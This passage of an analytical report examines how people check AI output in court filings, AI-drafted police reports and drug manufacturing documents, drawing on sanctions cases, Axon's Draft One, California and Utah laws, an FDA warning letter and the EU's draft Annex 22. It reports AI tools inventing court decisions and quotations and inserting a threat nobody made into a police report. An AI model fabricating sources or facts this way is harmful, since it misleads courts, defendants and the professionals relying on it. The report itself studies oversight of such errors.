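The appeal judges searched for the citations, cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. They also imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer, the most their rules allow. They made no finding about how the invented decisions got into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

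The order might easily have been upheld, because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. The appeal court set that presumption aside only because someone had looked up the citations and found that they were invented.

### Federal orders released without review

Two federal judges withdrew orders in the summer of 2025 after lawyers in the cases noticed AI-related errors. In New Jersey, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities case, violating a policy that the judge had communicated only verbally. In Mississippi, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. The errors included misquoted state law and invented quotations from defendants, according to the Senate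 Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, and that staff had released these drafts before that review. If so, review was skipped in both cases, and they provide no evidence about how well it works. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft could reach the public record as a court order.

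Neals has since put the AI policy in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printout of each cited decision to the final draft. The printing rule is a good control because nobody can print a decision that doesn't exist. It also leaves a record, although the printouts don't prove that anyone read the decisions.

### A large firm with a written policy and a second reader

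*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, is the most detailed account of a failure inside a large firm and includes the lawyers' own statements about who did what. The firm, Butler Snow, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. The retired judge Ralph Artigliere points out in *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) that the firm had an AI committee and written AI policies.

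In May 2025, a lawyer at the firm drafted two routine motions and sent them to the two partners who supervised him. One partner wanted more decisions to support two points and asked ChatGPT for them. He added four citations to the first motion and one to the second without looking any of them up. He later said he had known about the firm's limits on AI and had not complied with them.

The drafter, who was the second person to read the new citations, read the revised motions for grammar and typing errors. He told the court that he didn't usually check citations his supervisors had added, and that he had not known these came from ChatGPT. The partner who had added the citations approved the first motion. The drafter sent the second to both partners for final approval and received no further changes. He then signed and filed the motions, each with four lawyers' names at the end.

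The prisoner's lawyers reported all five citations within eight days of the first filing. The judge searched for the decisions herself and could not find them either. She publicly reprimanded the drafter and both partners, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She did not punish the firm, which in her view had "acted reasonably" to prevent such misconduct, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

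The drafter trusted a senior colleague and didn't know that a machine had supplied the citations, so automation bias cannot explain his failure. A rule that people must verify AI output protects a firm only if they know which text is AI output, and here only the person breaking the rule knew. A rule that someone must look up every citation, whoever added it, would not have depended on that knowledge.

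A general rule to check AI output can also fail. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a well-known American law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in a letter for errors in an emergency motion, some of them from AI. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI, and instructed them in its manual to check every answer and citation independently. It also had a separate procedure for reviewing citations. The firm reported that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had not caught the errors. It did not say who had carried out the review or how.

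Lawyers at another large firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors while representing the other side. Earlier that year, lawyers from the same firm had failed to catch a co-counsel's AI errors in a different case, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. This is only an anecdote, and the two cases may have involved different lawyers, but people probably read an opponent's filing more sceptically than a colleague's.

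Relying on opposing lawyers to catch invented citations would be risky. David Lat, who writes a newsletter about the legal profession, notes that they usually bring AI errors to the court's attention, but he also describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides cited invented decisions.

### What lawyers have to verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Courts have interpreted this to mean that lawyers must read the decisions they cite. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer said that he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cited decisions did not exist. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination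 to Sanctions* (2026), the judge held that even if she accepted his whole explanation, he would still have broken the rule by citing decisions he hadn't read.

A mostly accurate brief is no defence either. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a lawyer in a New York appeal pointed out that 90% of his citations were correct, but the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the false ones.

According to Vaquill's summary of the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers who manage a firm must establish clear AI policies, and the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion sets no minimum. Some courts have been more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the decisions they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately.

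Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little chance to check. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge fined only the other two, according to *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026).

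Invented court decisions are the easiest errors to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. The table adds what a reviewer would have to do to find each type of error.

| Type of error | Share of errors | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented decision | 53% | Look up the citation |
| Real decision, wrongly described | 26% | Read the decision and compare it with the claim |
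| False quotation | 20% | Open the decision and search for the words |

If it takes one minute to look up a decision and 20 minutes to read it closely enough to judge a claim about it, then a brief with 60 citations takes one hour to check the first way and 20 hours the second. A lawyer may only look up the decisions and feel that the brief has been checked. The 26% is probably too low, because these checks take opponents and judges just as long, and they will miss more of the errors that take longer to find.

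Most of the errors that Sullivan & Cromwell corrected were of the harder kinds to catch. The corrections covered 42 paragraphs in six documents, and the firm attributed some of the errors to people rather than AI. One citation had the right case name but the wrong volume, page and year. Elsewhere the firm replaced a supposed quotation with a description of what the court had decided. A reviewer who only searched for the case names would have found most of the cases and missed these errors.

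### Sanctions and the trend in cases

Many judges hope that penalties will make lawyers check their citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama held that reprimands and modest fines were not deterring lawyers, and that a penalty should be severe enough to make the misuse of AI unprofitable. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* argues for more calibrated sanctions that deter misconduct but remain fair to everyone involved.

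By Vaquill's count, the number of American entries in the database that involve lawyers rose from four for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 466, or 2.25 times as many as 2025. The penalties so far have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations.

But they may have reduced the share of lawyers who do so. Lawyers' use of AI has grown over the same period, and nobody knows how many filings they prepare with it. If that number tripled between 2025 and 2026 while the number of cases rose 2.25-fold, the share of AI-assisted filings that led to a case would have fallen by a quarter. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented citations, which would raise the number of cases even if lawyers' habits stayed the same.

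Including people without lawyers would make the trend even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) cites a study in which the share of civil cases brought by self-represented people outside prison rose from 11% to 16.8% over about five years. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers’ AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that these litigants also face less of a deterrent, at least in New York, where judges have not been imposing large fines on them.

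Some lawyers kept citing invented cases after a court had warned or punished them. When the lawyer in Flycatcher was ordered to explain his false citations, his response contained another one, and so did a brief he submitted afterward. The judge entered judgment against his client and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. In LiveVideo, another New York case, the court imposed a financial penalty on a company and its lawyer in September 2025. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the company still cited invented decisions in later motions and in its April 2026 response to a request for further sanctions. These are extreme cases, and the database would not show lawyers who started checking their citations after a first penalty.

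Even a lawyer whose false citations reach a judge may face little or no penalty. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money (median $3,000). UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority declined to punish false citations, over one judge's dissent. Courts also tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit the problem quickly, which encourages honesty after someone finds an error but does less to encourage checking beforehand.

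A larger penalty also has little effect on someone who sees no risk, like the over-trusting worker in Lijo's model. The drafter at Butler Snow was in a similar position because he had no reason to think his supervisor's citations might be invented.

Firms can instead make citation checks harder to skip. Gordon Rees, another large firm, reimbursed more than $55,000 in legal fees after opponents accused it of misusing AI in a bankruptcy case. It then adopted a policy requiring a citation check for every brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*.

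### What automated citation checks can catch

Because citations have a standard form, a program can extract them from a brief, look them up in a database and flag those that don't match. Charlotin has built such a checker, PelAIkan. A simple lookup takes little effort and is no more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. It can also help courts keep up with the volume of filings. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that when anyone can submit documents and AI makes them easy to write, the work of reviewing them can grow faster than the number of reviewers. His argument does not apply to questions that a mechanical check can settle, such as whether a decision exists.

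The lookup has to compare the whole citation. In Johnson v. Dunn, three of the five false citations used the names of real cases. One was an appeal about a criminal sentence and another was a traffic case from 1939. The third citation gave the correct docket number (the court's number for the case), but no decision in that case made the point the motion cited it for.

A program can also search a decision for a quotation. Judging whether the decision supports a lawyer's claim requires interpretation, and an AI tool that attempts this can be wrong. Wingate and Neals wrote that their citation-checking software includes AI and that clerks have to verify its work. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Those tools may have improved since, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used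 CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal database Westlaw.

Checking the citations in a brief will not reveal an important decision that the brief omits, and deleting a false citation does not correct the argument it supported. In an Oregon case, lawyers removed invented decisions from a filing but left the statements of law that had relied on them. According to Vaquill, the judge called this a cover-up. The financial penalties in the case came to about $110,000.

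A July 2026 ruling describes lawyers who used generative AI to revise the text of a brief and admitted that they had not verified the citations before filing it (Delaware Courts, 2026). An AI tool can change a citation while improving the sentence around it, so a check made before the last edit does not cover the filed version.

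## Police reports drafted by AI, and the missing record of what officers changed

A police report is harder to check than a legal citation because checking it requires the recording of the incident. Finding out whether an officer corrected an AI draft also requires the draft. Checking matters because, as *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out, a police report is often the only official account of an incident and can influence charges, detention and plea bargains.

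Draft One is an AI report-writing tool from Axon, an American maker of Tasers and body cameras. By July 2026, 600 American police departments were using the tool and it had contributed to 600,000 reports, according to company figures in *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

### How Draft One writes a report

When an officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge, and chooses a length of 200 to 800 words. The system suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or speak them. A language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and the officer's entries,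 by default in the first person.

The model behind Axon's Draft One works from speech and does not process the video. It cannot report a smell of alcohol or a clenched fist unless someone mentioned it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do. Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, but a department can turn it on for both.

The details of the best-known error are unreliable. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated a story that AI software had described a Heber City officer turning into a frog because the body camera had picked up a Disney film. The story came from a Heber City sergeant in FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, which placed the incident in December 2025. But The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the city's police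 chief, Parker Sever, told a similar story in late October, before his department's trial began. Sever had heard it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, and thought the film was something like Harry Potter. Neither local account reproduces the police report. An error like this probably happened, though perhaps not in Heber City.

Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an error from Australia that is more dangerous than the frog because it is harder to notice. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman said there had been no threats. Police found the error while testing the tool on an old case. The false sentence fits naturally in a police report, so an officer would have to remember the conversation or replay it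 to notice the mistake.

### The safeguards before an officer signs

Draft One leaves bracketed blanks where the recording lacked information. An officer cannot submit a report that still contains blanks, but can delete them without filling them in.

A department can also have the software insert obvious errors, which officers must remove before they can submit the report. One of Axon's examples is an international spy network made up of highly trained squirrels. An officer who skims the draft will probably notice the squirrels but could still miss a threat that nobody made. The department also cannot use this setting to measure how often officers catch the inserted errors, because every submitted report has had them removed and the log entries that Axon describes do not include failed attempts.

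Another optional setting requires officers to change 10% to 40% of the words. Deleting or moving words counts, so an officer can meet the requirement without checking any facts. Officers must change even accurate drafts, which could introduce errors.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement, which the department can customise. In the default version, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report in detail and that it accurately records their recollection, and agrees to testify to it if needed. But reading the draft may change that recollection. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI-generated report affected 432 people's memory of a domestic violence incident after they had read an accurate summary of it. It found that errors in such reports can distort memory, and that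 actively reviewing the report gives only partial protection. The participants had read about the incident rather than attended it, so the effect on officers may differ.

Replaying the recording is a better check than memory, but Axon's default permissions can prevent it. When a department creates a new type of user account, users with that type of account can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the recordings until an administrator allows it. If the software misheard a word, comparing the draft with the transcript will not reveal the error.

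### Time saved and time spent checking

The main controlled study of Draft One, *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), found that access to the tool made no significant difference to the time officers spent writing reports. It was a randomised trial with an analysis plan published in advance, and it covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized police department. A further analysis of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result. The trial tested an early version, and newer models may need fewer corrections, but officers still have to add details that nobody said aloud and check the rest of the draft.

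Axon's customer surveys suggest a saving of about 300,000 hours, or half an hour per report, based on customers' estimates rather than timings. Later independent evidence is less favourable, though some of it concerns other tools. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied software that wrote witness statements for police in Hertfordshire, England. The software added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that opposes AI-written police reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because the time officers spent reviewing drafts reduced the saving.

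A pilot in Summit County, Utah, suggests that some of the apparent time savings depend on officers not reading closely. Six deputies used Draft One for 90 days with the setting that inserts obvious errors switched on. A sergeant told The Park Record that the setting forced deputies to read and correct each report, which made the time savings less impressive. The sheriff's office considered the setting essential and decided not to buy the tool. In Heber City, where one officer reported finishing an hour's work in eight minutes, the setting was off, and Sever had not known it existed. Neither department published timings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

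Sever expected supervisors and the records department to catch any faulty reports. In a newer experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 experienced police supervisors to judge 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The supervisors did not know which these were, and guessed no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, equivalent to a fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile, but approved about 22% of each kind. The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence because it was one of several measures and only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). It also reflects how accurate the reports seemed, not how many errors they contained.

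### Why the first draft matters

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police records, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not keep the first draft or any later version. Officers at many departments copied the finished text into a separate records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The final report did not show which words came from the AI and which from the officer.

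Axon had chosen this design. At a roundtable about the product, one of its managers said the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices, and that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. A statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* adds that police have traditionally saved only the final, approved report. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody requires officers to save every version they type. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One adds text from a second source. The comparison is reasonable if the only question is which account the officer stands behind, but checking whether officers correct the AI's mistakes requires the AI's original draft.

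An auditor cannot work out the detection rate from signed reports alone. Suppose they check 1,000 signed reports from each of two departments against the recordings and find 30 wrong reports in each.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 40 | 300 |
| Errors that officers corrected | 10 | 270 |
| Signed reports with an error | 30 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 90% |

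Officers in department B are much better at finding errors, while department A has a more accurate drafting system. Without the drafts, the auditor sees only 30 wrong reports in each department and cannot tell the two departments apart. Officers might also have introduced some of the errors themselves. Rerunning the recordings through Draft One would not solve the problem, because the model may write something different and the system does not store the details that officers typed or spoke.

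The remaining logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, so departments had a stated review requirement but little evidence of how officers carried it out. Some departments could not identify which reports had been written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them, while the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

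Axon has since changed the design. Its guide, revised in May 2026, describes a department-wide report on Draft One use and a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that keeps original drafts. Axon links this feature to new laws that require departments to retain them. The feature is off by default and saves the draft that the officer saw before inserting it into the report. The system does not save edited versions, so an auditor has to compare the original with the signed report to find the changes.

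### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The state's public defenders' association sponsored the bill. The table compares SB 524 with Utah's S.B. 180, which took effect in May 2025. The table is based on summaries of the two laws by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, and on the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

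| Provision | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report names the AI program and states that AI helped write it | The report states that it contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer signs to verify that the report is accurate | The author certifies that the report is accurate |
| First draft | The agency keeps it for as long as the official report | No such duty |
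| Audit trail | Records who used AI and which footage the report relied on | No such duty |

Under Utah's rules, a defence lawyer learns that AI helped write a report and that someone vouched for it. An auditor has the material to examine what that person changed only under California's rules. Those rules also establish that the first draft is not the officer's official statement, so a lawyer who finds a mistake in the draft should not be able to present it as the officer's own earlier account.

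The duty to keep drafts is narrow. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a first draft is the initial document or narrative "produced solely by AI". But an officer using Draft One can add details before the model writes anything, and the system saves the resulting draft without a separate copy of what the officer added. A false statement in that draft may therefore have come from the officer, and an auditor might wrongly credit the AI with something the officer remembered.

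California agencies also have to switch draft retention on. An agency that keeps reports longer than footage could break the law by using the optional setting that deletes a draft along with its recordings. If a draft outlasts its recording, an auditor can still see what the officer changed but may no longer be able to tell whether the change was right.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI assistance, though they said they might accept them once the technology improves. This ban avoids the question of whether officers review drafts properly, but enforcing it depends on officers disclosing their use of AI. The supervisors in Adams's experiment could not have identified the AI-assisted reports by reading them.

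### What a retained draft can show

With the first draft, the signed report and the recording, an auditor can see which errors the officer corrected, which remained and which the officer added. Doing this for a random sample gives an estimate of the detection rate, but it takes a lot of work. If 2% of drafts contain a material error, the auditor has to check 1,000 drafts against recordings to find about 20. If officers corrected 10 of those, the true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%.

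A retained draft is much weaker evidence about a single report, which is usually what a court has to consider. If the draft was accurate, a careful officer and one who never read it would both leave it unchanged. If the officer left an error in, they may have skipped the review, or read every word and misremembered the incident. Edits don't prove careful checking either, as the study of AI-drafted replies to patients showed.

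The times in the log can sometimes show that a review was inadequate. An officer who signed a 700-word report 15 seconds after the draft appeared could not have read it properly. A gap of 20 minutes does not show whether the officer checked the draft, because they may have spent that time replaying the recording or answering another call.

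## Drug manufacturing: an American enforcement letter and a draft European rule

Drug manufacturers had a formal review step long before generative AI. They must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a body of rules on how to make, test and document medicines. The rules cover the whole process because a laboratory can test only a few tablets from each batch. In the United States, every manufacturer must have a quality unit, a group with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, procedures and finished batches. The unit reviews each batch's production records before the company releases the batch for sale, and its members sign for what they approve.

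### What inspectors found at Purolea

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, for three days. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. According to BioSpace, a biotechnology news site, it appears to be the first such letter to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing.

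Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits that a product or ingredient must meet. A master production record is the template that staff follow for every batch, so an error in it can affect all of them.

FDA found that the firm had failed to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with GMP. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The regulation does not mention AI, and it would apply equally if a consultant had written the documents.

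The letter does not identify a specific error in any of the documents. The violation was the failure to review them, so Purolea would have broken the rule even if every document had been correct. The case therefore reveals little about how well people check AI output.

### The requirement that the AI agent never mentioned

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which FDA requires under 21 CFR 211.100. Process validation means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product within its specifications. For example, if a procedure tells staff to mix a cream for 20 minutes, the company would test samples from different parts of the tank to check whether 20 minutes is long enough. Purolea replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never told it.

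This was an omission, and someone who did not know the rule would not have found it by reading the AI-written documents. The mixing procedure could be clear, accurate and consistent with the specification. Comparing the documents might not help either, because an agent that left validation out of one could leave it out of all of them.

Someone who knew GMP well would probably have noticed that process validation was missing. A less experienced reviewer could have found the gap by going through the regulations one requirement at a time and looking for the document that met each one. But the reviewer would have needed to get the list of requirements from somewhere other than the AI agent. Purolea seems to have relied on the agent both to learn the rules and to write the documents meant to meet them.

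*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who came to a similar conclusion. Kalie Richardson of Hyman, Phelps & McNamara thought that nobody at Purolea knew enough about GMP to recognise when the AI was wrong. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the firm lacked epistemic access, which telling its staff to read more carefully would not have solved.

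FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production, its quality unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent produces or recommends. That instruction alone would not have prevented the missing validation, because the agent had produced nothing about validation for anyone to review. FDA also recommended that the firm, if it resumes, hire a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation and help it comply with GMP. This advice fits the problem better because it would bring in someone who knows the requirements.

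### Violations that had nothing to do with AI

Most of the letter concerns kinds of failure that predate AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. It also relied on suppliers' test certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA classed two of the products as unapproved new drugs.

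FDA did not attribute any of these violations to AI, and they would probably have led to a warning letter even without the AI finding. The Purolea case is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a well-run quality unit reviews AI drafts.

Lawyers saw the letter as ordinary enforcement. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that it was a "traditional action where AI is heavily involved". He said FDA had often cited firms for weak quality units, but this one was weak because software had replaced people. Richardson did not think FDA objected to companies drafting documents with AI. Regulators took a similar view at a conference that month. As Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation*, FDA's Adam Fisher said the main message was the need for human intervention and ultimate responsibility. Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) added that normal GMP still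 applies.

### How much review "any output" requires

The instruction to Purolea covers "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA addressed it to one firm with a poor record, but Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, has since applied it to manufacturers in general. He said that an expert from the quality unit must clear an AI agent's output before anyone acts on it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article from Boiani's firm. In the letter, FDA asked only for an "authorized" person, which is a weaker requirement because Purolea could have authorised someone to sign the documents who did not know what was missing.

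Taken literally, "any output" includes much more than procedures and specifications. An agent that searches old records and suggests which ones to read first also makes recommendations. If the quality unit had to clear each suggestion, the tool would save little time. The article raises the question of whether FDA might accept less review as a company demonstrates that a tool is reliable, which would give companies a reason to invest in better tools. Until FDA answers, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they could be held responsible for violations.

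The existing regulation requires the quality unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications, so a company cannot review only a sample of them. It can still vary how much time reviewers spend on each document and what they compare it with. Sampling may be reasonable for other kinds of output.

The extent to which validation can justify less review also depends on how many documents a company can test. If it tests a drafting tool on 30 procedures and finds no material errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 procedures without a material error, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A small manufacturer may not have 300 comparable procedures, though a large one may have thousands of reports on minor production problems. The case for reducing review is therefore stronger for those reports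 than for master production records, because there are few such records and an error in one can affect many batches.

According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, an industry body called the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) argued in earlier comments to FDA that human involvement should be proportional to a model's use and risk. ISPE thought that models that make suggestions for people to follow up needed less human involvement than models that make decisions themselves, and that decisions such as releasing a batch needed the most. This is sensible as long as people do follow up. Purolea's agents only wrote documents, but the firm used those documents without the review that should have followed.

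The article from Boiani's firm suggests that FDA could assess AI tools itself, perhaps through a voluntary programme. FDA has occasionally approved products that manufacturers use for quality control, such as reagents that detect bacterial toxins. A central assessment would mean that manufacturers didn't each have to repeat the same tests, but it would not show whether a particular firm's reviewers could find the tool's remaining errors. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace that she expected more detailed FDA guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years.

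### What the European draft allows

European regulators have proposed keeping generative AI out of the most important manufacturing decisions. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition to the EU's GMP guidelines. The six-page draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It could affect companies outside Europe, because manufacturers exporting to the EU are expected to meet EU GMP wherever they operate, as Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

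In critical applications, the draft accepts only models that are static, meaning they do not learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. An image classifier that accepts or rejects vials could meet both conditions. The draft states that generative AI and large language models should not be used in these applications.

Companies could still use generative AI for non-critical work, but staff with adequate qualifications and training would always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose. The draft calls this "human-in-the-loop", but it doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. It also uses the term for a model that provides input to a human decision.

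The draft does not define "direct impact", so it is unclear how the rule would apply to documents like Purolea's. A master production record affects product quality, but if a qualified person checks and approves an AI draft, a company could argue that the AI's impact is only indirect. The exclusion would hardly restrict drafting if regulators accepted that argument, but if they rejected it, Europe would prohibit a use that FDA allows with review.

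### Requirements for testing the model

The draft describes a thorough test for the models it permits. An expert in the manufacturing process first describes the model's intended use, including common and rare variations in the data. The expert also sets acceptance criteria (the levels of performance the model must reach), which the company approves before testing starts. The criteria should require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

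That comparison requires a company to know how well its people do the job now. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. Without that figure, a company could install a model that misses 10% of serious problems and not know whether its staff used to miss 5% or 20%.

The test data should represent the full range of the intended use, with enough cases in each relevant subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. This can take a lot of data. If 5% of a company's production problems are high-risk, a test of a classifier on 1,000 past cases will include only about 50 high-risk ones. If the classifier correctly identifies 45 of those, its true detection rate for high-risk cases could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

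The draft also sets out how to keep the test honest:

- The company should verify the correct answers in the test data, for instance by having several experts label the cases independently.
- Developers should not use the test data to build or train the model, and people with access to the test data should normally stay out of training.
- The company should record which data it used for testing, when and how many times.
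- Any failure to meet the criteria, or to use all the test data, needs an investigation and a justification.

After launch, the company should monitor the model's performance and whether incoming data still resemble its test data. Whenever the model, the system or the process changes, the company must assess whether to test again.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example from a manufacturer advised by its author, the consultant Sachin Bhandari. The manufacturer used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures or expected results. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A review of several months of results then showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as low or medium risk, although some should have been high.

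The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the site in question did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool gave a lower rating. A reviewer looking at one deviation at a time was unlikely to see the pattern. Testing under the draft's requirements could have exposed the pattern before launch, because they list geographical site as one possible basis for subgroups. The manufacturer now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

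### Monitoring the reviewer

The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Depending on how important the process is and how well the company has tested the model, someone may have to review or test every output. The amount of review can therefore depend on the amount of testing, which partly answers the question that FDA has left open.

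The exchange is risky if reviewers are less effective than the company assumes. Suppose full testing would have led the company to cut a model's error rate from 5% to 1%. If the company skips that work, its reviewers must catch 80% of the errors to reach the same 1%. The physicians in the study of AI-drafted patient replies caught about a third, and reviewers who did no better would let through errors in about 3.3% of all outputs.

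Monitoring could reveal such a shortfall, but the draft calls for acceptance criteria for the model and not for a minimum detection rate for the reviewer. A reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent but catches no errors. The monitoring clauses also apply only when a company has reduced its testing, and they belong to rules for static, deterministic models. For generative AI in non-critical work, the draft only allows companies to consider its principles where applicable. A company could therefore use a language model without measuring how well its reviewers find errors.

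To fill this gap, Drapeau proposes that companies test a reviewer and an AI system together, as makers of sterile drugs test their operators and equipment. Before making such a drug, a company replaces the product with a liquid in which microbes can grow and runs the process. Operators carry out all their usual tasks, and any growth shows that contamination got in. Either the equipment or the operators' technique can cause a failure, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing on the other.

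Under this proposal, a person would qualify to review a particular version of a system for a particular task. To qualify, they would have to catch known types of failure under realistic time pressure, such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation or an altered fact. This is a much better measure than attendance at an AI course. Drapeau's examples do not include a missing requirement, but Purolea's case suggests adding one.

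The proposal could also become expensive. A site with ten reviewers and two AI systems, each used for three tasks, would have to qualify 60 combinations of reviewer, system and task. A material update to one system would require the site to reassess 30 of them. Companies would have to decide which updates are material, and those that rent a model may not know about every update.

### The dispute over generative AI in critical uses

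The draft does not explain why it excludes generative AI. Drapeau thinks the exclusion may not last, but makes a good case that the draft's controls fit language models badly. The table summarises four of the difficulties and adds possible ways to reduce them.

| Control in the draft | Difficulty with a language model from an outside provider | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Test data are independent of training data | The manufacturer cannot inspect the training data | Test on records created after training ended |
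| The system records what led to each decision | The model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer | Require a source for each claim and check it |
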